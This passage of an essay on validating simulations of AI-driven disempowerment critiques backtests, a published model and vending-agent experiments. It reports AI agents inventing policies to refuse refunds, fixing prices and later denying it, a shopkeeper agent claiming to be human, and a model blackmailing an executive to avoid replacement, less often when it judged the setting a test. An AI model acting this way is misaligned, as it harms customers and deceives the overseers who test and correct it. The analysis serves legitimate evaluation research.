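A projection published before the event is a better test than a backtest, because the modellers didn't know the outcome. But a scenario projection assumes conditions that rarely match what happens. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, separate two reasons a projection can miss. One is scenario deviation, where the assumed conditions didn't occur. The other is model miscalibration, where the projection would have been wrong even if they had. They argue that miscalibration matters more for judging a model, because people made decisions using its projections for the assumed conditions.

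The two errors can cancel out. Suppose the purchasing company's model projected a delegated share of 80% if large purchases doubled to 200 a month. Purchases rose only to 160, and the observed share was 80%, so the projection looks perfect. But the model assumed that reviewers could properly read 40 purchases a month, and with 160 purchases it would have projected 75%. The real reviewers managed only 32. If purchases had reached 200, the delegated share would have been 84%:

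projected − observed = (projected − share with 200 purchases) + (share with 200 purchases − observed)

80 − 80 = (80 − 84) + (84 − 80)

The model was four points too optimistic, but slower growth offset the error and hid it. Howerton and Lessler suggest also adding the absolute values of the two errors, which gives eight points here.

In practice, nobody observes the 84%, so the designer has to estimate either it or the error. Howerton and Lessler compare three methods. The simplest is to score only projections whose assumptions came close to reality and treat the remaining gap as harmless. The second is to rerun the model for many places using the conditions that occurred there, measure each error, and fit a curve showing how the error changes with conditions. The curve's value at the assumed conditions is the estimated error. The third is to use the real outcomes in all those places to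 estimate what would have happened under the assumed conditions, then compare the projection with that estimate.

Howerton and Lessler tested these methods on simulated epidemics in 50 places, where they knew the right answer. The models projected infections at vaccination rates of 30% and 50%, and the actual rates fell in between. Scoring only the closest scenario gave biased results. Fitting the errors matched their true distribution in 14 of 20 comparisons, and estimating the missing outcomes did so in 10. Howerton and Lessler still prefer to estimate the outcomes in most cases, partly because the other method depends on someone rerunning the model without using anything learned since. They acknowledge that the test conditions were favourable, because the data were accurate and the models had roughly the right structure.

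A company with 50 offices that grew at different speeds could use either of the last two methods if it accounted for other differences between the offices. Neither method would work for a single projection about one country, because one outcome is not enough to fit a curve. A scenario is also easier to check if it describes something the company can measure, such as "purchases double", rather than something people could dispute afterwards, such as "AI progress is rapid". Howerton and Lessler recommend writing the evaluation plan when designing the scenarios, so that nobody can choose a flattering method later.

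### Agents that already know the ending

Language-model agents may pass a backtest because the case is in their training data, a risk that *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* also raises. If agents playing Australian officials abandon Robodebt in its fourth year, they might be responding to complaints or reproducing what they were trained on. Leaving the outcome out of the prompt doesn't help, because the model can still recall it from training.

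One remedy is for the designer to disguise the case by changing the names, dates, places and type of benefit while keeping the workload, the incentives and everyone's legal powers. The designer can then ask the model, in a separate conversation, which real event the description resembles. The disguise has failed if the model names Robodebt, but a different answer doesn't prove that it worked, because the agents may still follow a familiar plot in which an unjust scheme ends with an inquiry. A heavy disguise can also remove details that affected the outcome.

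Another option is to use events that happened after the model's training data ends. This is the cleanest remedy in principle, but the designer has to be sure of the cutoff date and block web searches. It also limits the cases to recent ones, and few institutions lose and regain influence within a year or two.

The designer can also change a cause and see whether the ending changes. If agents still abandon the disguised scheme on schedule after the designer removes the right to go to court, they are probably reciting the history from memory. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a report on a platform for simulating societies, includes an experiment of this kind, although it wasn't about memory. The researchers started with Chicago's population from the 2010 census, displaced 15% of the simulated households at random and let them choose where to move. Segregation between Black and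 white residents, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.716 to 0.782, about halfway back to the real figure of 0.835.

The language model's training data probably included the fact that Chicago is segregated. But when Zhang and colleagues removed race from the prompts in a test on part of the city, the segregation index fell by 0.033 instead of rising by 0.110. Removing race should have had less effect if the agents were only reproducing a memorised map. This isn't conclusive, because mentioning race could also have been the cue that prompted the model to reproduce the map.

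Designers also know the history they are testing against. A designer who has read about Robodebt will include a court in the model, whether it uses equations or agents. This advantage is smaller if someone else chooses the held-back cases and keeps them secret until the model is finished.

### Comparing a simulation with official records

Zhang and colleagues also compared their simulations with several sets of real records. The most careful comparison concerns a monthly index of US manufacturing, based on a survey of purchasing managers, in which a value above 50 means expansion. A panel of 300 simulated firms answered the survey. Zhang and colleagues set the parameters on data from 2015 to 2018, developed the model on the next three years and tested it on later ones. For each month, the simulation received only information that was available at the time. The results for the 32 months after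 the stated end of the language model's training data were:

| Method | Average error in index points | Correct direction of change | Correct side of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated firms | 0.892 | 58.6% | 87.5% |
| Market consensus | 0.922 | 51.7% | 90.6% |
| No change | 0.894 | – | 84.4% |

The design is good, but the simulation beat a forecast of "no change" by only 0.002 points. Its reported accuracy in predicting direction matches 17 correct calls out of 29, against 15 for the consensus. Coin tosses would get at least 17 right about a quarter of the time. In the earlier test period, from January 2022 to October 2023, the simulation alone had a larger average error than the consensus (1.025 versus 0.936). Zhang and colleagues credit the later margin to the simulated survey process, but luck could easily explain it.

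Their simulation of consumer confidence looks more impressive because it beat 12 statistical baselines in the United States, the European Union and Japan over 75 months. However, each prediction blends the households' answers with the previous month's official figure, and none of the baselines is simply that figure. Zhang and colleagues also chose the blend's weights using six of the 75 months. By their account, the language model's training data ended in March 2026, the last month of the test, so the data might have included every outcome. That date is hard to reconcile with the model they name, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. If the training data ended earlier, it could not have included the outcomes for the last part of the test, but they don't report that part separately. They do report three months after the test, in which the simulation's average error was 2.74 points against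 3.53 for the best baseline, but three months are too few to settle whether it predicts better.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of the German car market, brand shares differed from official registrations by only 0.44 percentage points on average. The researchers had already used the registrations to adjust those shares, so the close match demonstrates calibration. They describe the result as a reconstruction rather than a forecast. Small absolute errors can also make a model look more accurate than it is. For the carmaker BYD, the average error was 0.157 points, almost a third of its average share of 0.508%.

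A simulation of Chinese drug procurement is closer to the purchasing company. Software agents playing the government, hospitals and drug firms learned strategies for 325 drugs, and Zhang and colleagues compared the winning bidders with the real ones. Agreement was 0.790 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A simpler simulation, in which only the firms made strategic choices, scored 0.006 less. The full simulation also produced 27% more social welfare than the simpler one, but that only compares two simulations and isn't evidence that either resembles real procurement in China.

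High accuracy can be misleading even without leakage. In a simulation of the MeToo movement on Twitter, agents matched the stances of their real counterparts 96.8% of the time. Yet they scored only 0.340 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises missing rare answers. If nearly all the users supported the movement, and the F1 score gives equal weight to support, neutrality and opposition, a program that always answered "support" would score about 0.33.

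### What a passed backtest supports

A model is validated for a stated use, and no historical case covers the conditions of AI disempowerment. A backtest can therefore support individual links in a model of disempowerment, under conditions like those in the cases, but it can't validate the whole model. If a model correctly predicts how long bad decisions lasted in welfare agencies whose data weren't used to build it, the designer has some reason to trust how it represents workload and appeals when simulating another agency.

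That result wouldn't support the couplings between pathways, because each of these cases mainly tests one pathway. It also wouldn't show that a defence works. A model can predict how many errors reviewers miss and still be wrong about what happens when reviewers get more time, as the models that fitted the same delegation records showed. The designer should therefore look for cases in which someone introduced a defence, such as a new right of appeal, and use the model to predict the change that followed. The number of cases matters too, since random guesses of "lost" or "kept" will be right in all three cases one time in eight.

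A failed backtest is easier to interpret than a successful one. If a model predicts that oil revenue would end Norwegian democracy, or that Australia's Robodebt scheme would still be running, then an assumption, a parameter or the coding of the case is wrong. The designer can find the fault or stop using the model for cases of that kind. Backtests are therefore better at eliminating models than at confirming them, and several models may pass.

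A link that passes a historical check can later stop holding. In the data Andersen and Ross used, a model fitted to the 1940s and 1950s and checked against the next two decades could have passed while treating oil as harmless to democracy. Governments then took control of oil revenue, and oil producers fell behind other countries on democracy. In all the cases here, institutions still depended on people. AI that removed this dependence could change the links at least as much as nationalisation changed the politics of oil, and there is no historical data from after such a change.

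## A published test examined step by step

Few published tests of defences against disempowerment combine coupled failures, rates drawn from evidence and a historical check. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Subramanyam Sahoo, 2026) attempts all three. Its appendix gives the equations, parameters and data, so readers can follow the test step by step.

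### The argument

Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting risks that build up slowly. Sahoo argues that AI systems will make it worse if they rank information by the attention it attracts. Officials respond to the latest outrage because the public rewards visible action and gives no credit for preventing a disaster. Agencies that work on prevention lose funding and experienced staff. Governments then understand their problems less well and leave more decisions to AI, which gives the remaining experts even less practice.

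Sahoo expects that rebuilding human expertise will eventually cost so much that no institution would choose it over the AI system. He also worries that AI systems will keep following the values people held when they built them, even after people have changed their minds.

The argument is more specific than the general case for gradual disempowerment. Sahoo predicts which institutions will weaken first and lists signs to look for, such as prevention experts leaving their jobs sooner and people challenging AI recommendations less often.

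### The equation and its results

The main quantity is C, an institution's capacity to contest and change what an AI system recommends. In words, the equation is:

next year's C = this year's C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity went unused)

D is the delegated share. Sahoo uses δ (delta) for the 0.08 and α (alpha) for the 0.09. An institution that delegates half its decisions loses 4% of its capacity in a year, or 13% if it also leaves that capacity idle. D rises when AI systems amplify public outrage. It also rises as C falls, so delegation and lost capacity reinforce each other.

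Sahoo reports how long each defence postpones the point of no return:

| Defence | Years until the loss is irreversible |
|---|---|
| None | 18 ± 3 |
| Contestability registers and impact-weighted floors | 25 ± 4 |
| Protected capacity budgets | 38 ± 5 |
| Full package | Beyond typical policy horizons, with capacity recovering |

A contestability register records people's objections to AI decisions. Impact-weighted floors guarantee some priority to problems that could do great harm, and protected budgets pay for human expertise even during a crisis. The full package adds decisions reserved for human deliberation, forums for revising the values that AI systems follow, and barriers between systems. Sahoo concludes that procedural remedies only delay the problem and that governments need to redesign their institutions.

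### Trying to reproduce the figures

To rerun the model, a reader needs a formula for the delegated share. The appendix gives only its direction, which is up with outrage and down with capacity. It also omits the level of outrage over time, the starting capacity, the value of the threshold and the rule for deciding when capacity counts as unused. These choices matter a great deal. If the delegated share stayed constant, this much of the original capacity would remain after 18 years:

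| Delegated share | Capacity in use | Capacity never used |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 8% |
| 100% | 22% | 3% |

A threshold anywhere between 3% and 48% could therefore produce the 18-year result.

The recovery under the full package is harder to explain, because the equation multiplies each year's capacity by a number that is never above 1, so capacity can't rise. Either the simulation included a term that the appendix leaves out, or the recovery didn't come from this equation. Crossing the threshold has no effect in the equation, because capacity follows the same rule above and below it.

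None of the defences appears in the equations either. Extending 18 years to 25 would require cutting yearly erosion by about 28%, and extending it to 38 would require a cut of about 53%. If Sahoo chose those reductions himself, the results are just his choices converted into years. In the simulation, the package that contains registers only helps, which conflicts with his own warning that registers can speed up disempowerment. He argues that people see their objections recorded and don't notice that AI systems review them and almost none succeed.

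The abstract describes economic, political and cultural losses that amplify one another, but the equations track only one capacity and one delegated share, coupled to each other. Sahoo acknowledges that outrage, which drives the whole process, is an input that nothing in the model can change. He also reports that AI systems locked into the values of 2026 would produce a "welfare divergence" of 68% by 2050, or 25% with forums for revising those values. The appendix has no equation for values, so a reader can't check either figure.

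Then there is the "± 3". Sahoo's model is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same answer. The margin must come from varying some input or from judgement, and the appendix doesn't explain which. It can't cover uncertainty about the erosion rates, because his own sensitivity analysis gives a much wider range:

| Scenario | Yearly loss under full delegation | Yearly loss from disuse | Years to the threshold |
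|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3% | 2% | 40–50 |
| Baseline | 8% | 9% | 15–20 |
| Fast | 15% | 15% | 8–12 |

These ranges give a clue about the missing settings. Suppose an institution that delegates everything and never uses its capacity crosses the threshold after 18 years at the baseline rates. At the slow rates, it would take 65 years with the disuse term and 49 without it. The 49-year figure fits the table, so disuse may have had little influence on the published results.

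Sahoo reports that the standard defences add 5 to 10 years in all three scenarios. A defence that cut erosion by 28% would add about 4 years in the fast scenario and more than 17 in the slow one, so his simulation must represent the defences in some other way.

Sahoo accepts that the timing is very uncertain but considers the existence of a threshold robust because it appears in every scenario. But his equation has the same fault as the two-equation example. If institutions always delegate something, capacity will eventually drop below any line the modeller draws, whatever the rates.

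### Checking the sources for the rates

Sahoo bases the 8% annual loss from delegation partly on a study that he says found people's accuracy at correcting AI decisions fell 10–15% a month. He then treats this as 10–15% a year and calls his own 8% conservative. At 10% a month, an institution that delegated everything would fall to 22% of its capacity in about 14 months instead of 18 years. He does convert a similar monthly figure for disuse to 60–95% a year, but still uses 9%.

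The study he cites contains no such monthly figure. The title and page numbers in his reference are from *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), but the year and several of the names are from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which is about how AI explanations affect how well people and AI perform together.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, online workers played a short game in which an AI system called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Accepting a correct judgement earned them 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost them 16. They could also press a button to get the right answer, but earned nothing for doing so. The researchers designed the game so that workers would learn when Marvin made mistakes without learning to judge the objects themselves, so the game couldn't measure any loss of skill at the task. Workers generally got better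 with more rounds, but improved very little when Marvin's errors followed no clean pattern.

Sahoo cites Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown (2009), *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, for the claim that unused complex skills decline by 10–20% a month. Their article is about short-term memory, such as holding a phone number in mind for a few seconds, and they argue that the passage of time isn't the main reason people forget such things. Unused skills may well fade, but the article gives no basis for a monthly rate.

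Several other references look doubtful. Sahoo cites Argote and Miron-Spektor's *Organizational Learning* (2011) for a loss of 5–15% of knowledge per task cycle, but its abstract presents a theoretical framework, and a rate per task cycle isn't a rate per year. His source for losses when staff change roles has a title about superintelligence and corporate capitalism. He credits a 1989 book on privatisation with tracking the UK Prison Service and takes a figure of 8% a year from it, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.

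The true rate could be 8%, but the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies are also consistent with faster or slower losses. For now, both the figure and the years calculated from it are assumptions. Using both rates may also count the same loss twice, because people who have handed their work to an AI system are no longer practising it.

### The budget check

For his historical case, Sahoo sorted US federal spending into prevention, such as preparedness and long-term planning, and crisis response, such as disaster relief. He reports that prevention spending, at 2020 prices, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and didn't recover when the economy did. He reads this as evidence that expertise lost during a crisis doesn't come back.

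He also reports that prevention fell from about 86% of total federal spending to about 52%. If $150 billion were 86% of the total, federal spending in 2007 would have been about $174 billion. The official figure, from *Federal government expenditures* in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, is $2,728 billion. For 2024, the implied total is $177 billion, while the Office of Management and Budget's *Federal Net Outlays* gives $6,735 billion. The official figures aren't adjusted for inflation, but inflation can't explain gaps this large. If Sahoo's dollar amounts are right, prevention made up roughly 5% of federal spending in 2007 and under 2% in 2024.

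The percentages might be shares of his two categories combined, in which case crisis spending rose from about $24 billion to $85 billion. To check this, a reader would need to know which budget lines he put in each category, but the appendix describes the categories only in general terms.

Even with corrected percentages, the series wouldn't test delegation to AI. It doesn't measure how many decisions agencies delegated, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, near the end of the period. Spending is also a poor measure of expertise. The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped discretionary spending, the part Congress sets each year, so prevention budgets could have shrunk even if the agencies had lost no skill.

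If spending did track capacity, the series could serve as a rough check on the disuse rate. Spending fell from $150 billion to $92 billion over 17 years, or 2.8% a year. Assuming no delegation, a 9% disuse rate would have produced a fall of 80% instead of 39% if capacity had been idle throughout. The 9% rate fits only if capacity was idle in about five of the 17 years, which can't be determined from budget figures.

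### The claim that survives and how to strengthen it

The claim that still holds is about what is possible under stated assumptions. If institutions lose capacity by delegating, delegate more as they lose it and never regain any, a defence that only slows the loss will delay the outcome without changing it. Sahoo's preference for protected budgets over registers is a sensible hypothesis, because budgets could pay for people to rebuild their skills, but his equation does not model that rebuilding.

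Adding it would be the most valuable repair. Here is an invented version with a relearning term similar to the one in Park and colleagues' model:

change in C = r × (1 − D) × C × (1 − C) − 0.08 × D × C

Here r is the speed of relearning, and C runs from 0 to 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that D = 1 − C, so that an institution with 70% of full capacity delegates 30% of its decisions. The equation then becomes:

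change in C = C × (1 − C) × (r × C − 0.08)

If r is 0.2, the model has a real threshold at C = 0.4, above which capacity recovers and below which it collapses. An institution that starts at 0.35 therefore collapses, but a defence that cuts erosion by 28% lowers the threshold to 0.29, so the same institution recovers. With relearning, even a modest defence can change the outcome, which Sahoo's equation rules out.

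The starting point also matters more in this version. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a self-described newcomer to AI safety, accepts Sahoo's causal chain but objects that he assumes institutions are healthy at the start. As one sign of earlier decline, it cites the rise in the share of US adults at the lowest literacy levels, from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Literacy is only an indirect sign of whether institutions work, but the objection exposes a weakness in the model. In Sahoo's equation with full delegation, starting with a fifth less capacity brings the threshold forward by less than three years. In the repaired version, starting at 0.36 instead of 0.45 leads to collapse instead of recovery.

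Sahoo should also publish the code and the missing settings, and write each defence as a change to a particular term. For registers, that means modelling how many objections people file, who reviews them and how many succeed, so that the simulation can show harms as well as benefits from registers. The two erosion rates should come from repeated tests of whether staff notice planted errors, and Sahoo should state the period of each measurement.

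A better historical check would compare agencies that adopted AI recommendations at different times. Sahoo's indicators, such as how long experts stay, would be a reasonable start. He calls for more than 30 years of data from at least ten organisations, but governments can't wait that long to choose a defence. Agencies about to introduce an AI system could test their staff first, because nobody can measure that baseline afterwards.

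## Deciding what carries over to a real organisation

Even a model with measured rates, published code and a sound historical check describes only the simulated organisation its designer built. A firm that wants to adopt a defence needs to know how well it would work given the firm's own staff and workload. Estimating this is the problem of transport, which simple arithmetic can sometimes solve.

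### Adjusting the effect to the firm's conditions

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, start with an imaginary medical trial in Los Angeles. The trial measures a treatment's effect in every age group, and doctors in New York, where people are older on average, want to know what to expect. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the New York doctors can keep the effect for each age group and average the effects using New York's ages:

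effect in the new setting = sum of (effect in each condition × share of that condition in the new setting)

For a firm, the condition might be workload instead of age. Suppose a simulated review rule cuts bad approvals, the percentage of bad orders that staff approve, by 30 points when reviewers have a light workload and by 5 points when they have a heavy one. The simulated reviewers have a light workload 80% of the time, but reviewers at the real firm have one only 20% of the time:

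simulation: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 points

real firm: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points

At any given workload, the rule works equally well in the simulation and in the firm. But a firm that copied the 25 from the simulation would still expect two and a half times the benefit it would get.

These sums assume that orders arrive at the same rate all year. If three times as many orders come in during heavy weeks, most orders reach reviewers when the rule is weakest, so the firm should weight by orders instead of weeks. Only about 8% of orders then arrive in a light week, and the expected effect falls to about 7 points.

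The adjusted figure is also less certain. With 80 light weeks and 20 heavy ones, a simulation might estimate the light-workload effect with a standard error of 2 points and the heavy-workload effect with one of 4. The 95% interval for the simulation's average would run from 21.5 to 28.5 points. For the real firm, where heavy weeks count most towards the average, it would run from about 4 to 16. The designer can narrow this second interval by simulating more heavy weeks.

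### What has to stay the same

The formula is correct only if the effect within each condition is the same in both settings, and this can fail even when the choice of condition seems sensible. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the trial recorded people's language skills instead of their ages. Skill doesn't change the treatment's effect, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, people with the same skill in the two cities will tend to differ in age, so adjusting for skill gives the wrong answer. A firm would make the same mistake if it used overtime as a sign of heavy workload after its finance director had banned overtime. Every week would look light, including busy weeks when reviewers signed forms without reading them.

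A defence can also change the condition its effect depends on. The firm's records might show a light workload 20% of the time, but a review rule adds reviews. If the rule halves the number of light weeks, its effect is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 points instead of 10, assuming that workload made no difference to bad approvals before the rule. The firm needs to know how busy its reviewers are with the rule in force. It could look at an office that already has such a rule, provided that no other factor explains both why that office adopted the rule and how busy it is.

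We cannot adjust a simulation's results to estimate a defence's effect under a condition the simulation never included, such as a month in which half the reviewers are on strike.

Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of these assumptions by drawing a diagram of what causes what and marking every variable that might come about differently in the two settings. A mark on workload matters little, because the firm can measure its own workload. A mark on bad approvals is more serious, because the 30 and the 5 may then be wrong for the firm. A designer who leaves a variable unmarked is claiming that the same mechanism produces it in both settings. If the designer can't defend that claim for any variable, every variable has to be marked and nothing carries over.

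### When people and rivals change the effect

A reviewer's refusal is final in the simulated company, but in a real one a senior manager may be able to reverse it with a phone call that leaves no record. Better data on workload would not reveal such reversals. If managers overturn half of the correct refusals, the rule's effect drops to 15 points in light weeks and 2.5 in heavy ones, and the firm's overall benefit falls from 10 points to 5.

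Informal authority can also leave an AI system with less control than its job title suggests. The manager of Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, is an AI agent called Luna. According to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a human clerk sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Anyone who simulated the shop from its organisation chart would overestimate how much Luna decides.

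Workarounds cause a similar error. Designers can include order-splitting if they have thought of it, but a trick known only to the firm's managers will weaken the rule at every workload. Li and Tao point out that a simulation made mainly of conversation may have no way to represent a defence that works by changing incentives, so the designer adds it to the prompts as an instruction. Agents told to respect a spending limit may then do so, and the simulation shows an effect that real managers, who have a reason to evade the limit, would not produce.

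Rivals matter because defences take time. If approval delays an order by three days and a competitor delivers the next morning, the firm may raise the approval limit from £50,000 to £200,000, after which most orders escape review. A law that imposed the same delay on every firm would remove this pressure. The effect of a rule that one firm adopts alone is therefore a poor guide to its effect when the whole industry adopts it, and vice versa.

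In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a more general argument, now called the Lucas critique, about the models governments used to choose economic policies. Relationships estimated under one policy depend partly on how people have adapted to it, so those relationships can change when the policy does.

A review rule can also fail because it changes how managers behave. Suppose an AI system recommends 100 bad orders a year. Without reviewers, managers are careful and stop 40 of them, so 60 go through. The firm finds that reviewers catch 30% of the bad orders they see, and predicts that a review rule will cut the 60 to 42. But managers become less careful once they know that someone else will check, and stop only 15. The reviewers still catch 30% of the remaining 85, but about 60 bad orders go through, as many as without the rule.

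The designer would have to model why managers check orders, since a more precise estimate of the reviewers' catch rate would not have helped. The model could give managers limited time and a penalty for bad purchases, and let them choose how careful to be. Its prediction would then depend on whether those goals and penalties resembled the real ones, which is one reason to try the rule on real managers.

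### Simulated and real vending businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put them in charge of both simulated and real shops. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

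In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran small, real shops in the company's offices with Andon Labs' help. The first version ran for about a month with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. The AI shopkeeper claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic then switched to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better tools and stricter procedures, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better, but he was judging his own project and gave no figures for a shop run by people.

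Newer models did better in both settings, so the broad trend carried over. It is hard to say how much of the improvement in the real shops came from the models, because Anthropic changed the tools and instructions during the same period, and its staff grew tired of pressing the shopkeeper for discounts. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and checked every purchase, so the real shops were less autonomous than the simulated ones.

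The failures carried over much less well. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a study in which Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung gave 20 models the simulated business to run. Agents invented company policies to avoid processing returns and agreed with competitors to fix prices. When the researchers charged agents for the computing they used, some began dismissing most refund requests, often without reading them. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 also steered its simulated rivals towards expensive suppliers and later denied it.

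In the real shops, Claude was more often the victim. It nearly signed a type of onion contract that a 1958 US law forbids. It also believed one employee's unsupported account of a vote and announced that another employee was now chief executive. Anthropic also lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. It started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism, and went broke. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice.

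A designer who had studied only the simulation might have added a rule against refusing refunds, when the real shops needed a rule against giving things away. Several differences between the two settings could explain this. Andon Labs tells the simulated agents that only the final bank balance counts, many of the simulated results come from newer models, and the simulation had no colleagues who enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper. A fair comparison would use the same model and instructions in both settings.

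Anthropic also tried something close to a defence by adding a second AI agent, as chief executive, to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the second agent approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the whole value of a sale. Measuring only discounts would therefore have made the supervision look successful. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. It credits more of the improvement to a procedure that made the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price than to the second agent. Because Anthropic made several changes at once, these figures don't isolate the effect of any one measure.

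Andon Market is a separate project that Andon Labs runs itself. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna, which runs on Claude, received $100,000 and a shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. According to Slashdot, an *SFGATE* reporter found $60,000 left about five months after the opening. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which could explain most of the drop if the budget covers rent. With only one shop and no human-run equivalent, we can't tell whether a person would have done better.

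Andon Labs used its experience with real machines to add dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds to the simulation. These additions probably made the simulation more realistic, but those machines can no longer serve as an independent check on it.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently because it has worked out that it is in a simulation, whereas a patient in a Los Angeles trial doesn't respond differently because of where the trial is held.

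In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test. This comparison groups runs by the model's own statements, so something else in its reasoning might have caused both the belief and the behaviour. The company's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) provides more direct evidence that the belief affects behaviour. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising artificial situations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Both models are at least a year old, so designers shouldn't assume these rates apply to newer ones.

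A simulation can make a weak defence look adequate if the AI system behaves better when it recognises the simulation. Suppose the system hides a fault in 1% of orders when it recognises a simulation and in 8% of real orders. A review rule that catches half of these faults would miss those in 0.5% of simulated orders and 4% of real ones. A ranking of two defences might still be right if the system misbehaves in the same ways in both settings, but less often in the simulation. The ranking could be badly wrong if one kind of misbehaviour disappears in the simulation, because a defence against it would then seem useless.

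Designers can make the simulation harder to recognise by using real documents, and can ask the model afterwards whether it suspected a test, although a "no" is weak evidence that it didn't. Comparing the simulated decisions with logs of the same AI system doing the same job in the firm is more informative, but those logs contain only the misbehaviour that somebody noticed.

### A stress test that two failing companies passed

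Real conditions can also drift away from a simulation after it is finished. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee US mortgages. From 2002, their regulator used a simulation of ten bad years to decide each quarter how much capital they needed. Both companies held far more than the required amount in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

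*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines what went wrong by rebuilding the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. The regulator had estimated default rates from mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997, and never updated them even though lending practices had changed. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times the predicted level. The regulator's scenario had house prices falling 11% from their peak, but actual prices fell 18%. Simulated prices also rose for the first ten quarters, a period when new mortgages become more likely to default.

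The test also assumed that the companies would take on no new business. They could therefore pass each quarter based on the loans they already held, even though the mortgages that contributed most to their failure were issued in 2007 and 2008.

Frame and colleagues then reran the test with default rates updated every quarter and with extra information about borrowers, such as credit scores. Updating the rates needed no foresight, and this version would have revealed a shortage of capital a year earlier than the original. When they also used the real fall in house prices as the scenario, the shortage appeared by the end of 2006, almost two years before the collapse. Nobody could have known in 2006 how prices would fall, and Frame and colleagues don't blame the regulator for choosing a milder scenario, since a test severe enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it saved.

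The regulator may not have updated them because the law required it to disclose the model in full. It had published every scenario, equation and parameter in the government's official journal, so changing them would have been cumbersome. A regulator can publish the model with a timetable for re-estimating it. Keeping the model secret would be a bad solution, because outsiders need the equations to find mistakes, as Sahoo's model shows.

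A purchasing company changes in similar ways. It hires new reviewers, finds new suppliers and may receive a new version of its AI system overnight. A test result should therefore expire when the AI system changes, or when the workload moves outside a range the designer stated in advance. The company can then repeat the test before relying on the rule again.

### What made a simulation useful to emergency planners

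*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of building a simulation with a university's emergency planners. In the first version, 100 language-model agents discussed a lockdown online and spread misunderstandings about it. The planners agreed that misinformation mattered but saw no way to check the result, partly because much of the real conversation in an emergency happens in private channels. The researchers and planners then switched to simulating an evacuation of the graduation ceremony, an event they could watch every year.

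Mistakes in the early versions were useful. The planners hadn't thought to mention that people with disabilities might need an exit with a ramp until they saw every agent moving at the same speed. They started using recordings of the third version, which had 3,000 agents, to train volunteers. In May 2025 the researchers watched the real ceremony and found that more than half the people there were relatives and friends. The worst congestion formed where students went to find them. The simulated crowd had consisted only of students, so the volunteers' training recordings had left out relatives and friends.

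The final version had 13,000 agents, including families. Opening an unused exit cut by 23% the time it took 80% of people to leave in severe weather, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The planners adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different kinds of emergency, and sent the exit proposal to a feasibility review.

Li and colleagues found that the planners became willing to use the simulation for imagined emergencies once it matched an ordinary exit, a process they call bootstrapping trust. This convincingly explains how people come to rely on a simulation, but it is a weak reason to rely on one. A calm crowd leaving a ceremony provides no data on how people respond to a bomb threat, when fear could change the effect of every instruction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed a real emergency and didn't test whether the new procedures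 made anyone safer.

Their conditions for a worthwhile simulation are still helpful. The users need a routine situation they can observe, decisions they have the power to change, and results in practical terms such as minutes or staff numbers. The planners had less use for results about bomb threats, partly because the police take charge then. A purchasing office meets all three conditions if its managers can set the approval limit. Li and colleagues expect more difficulty in fields such as national security, which often have no stable routine to check a simulation against.

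### From shadow running to wider use

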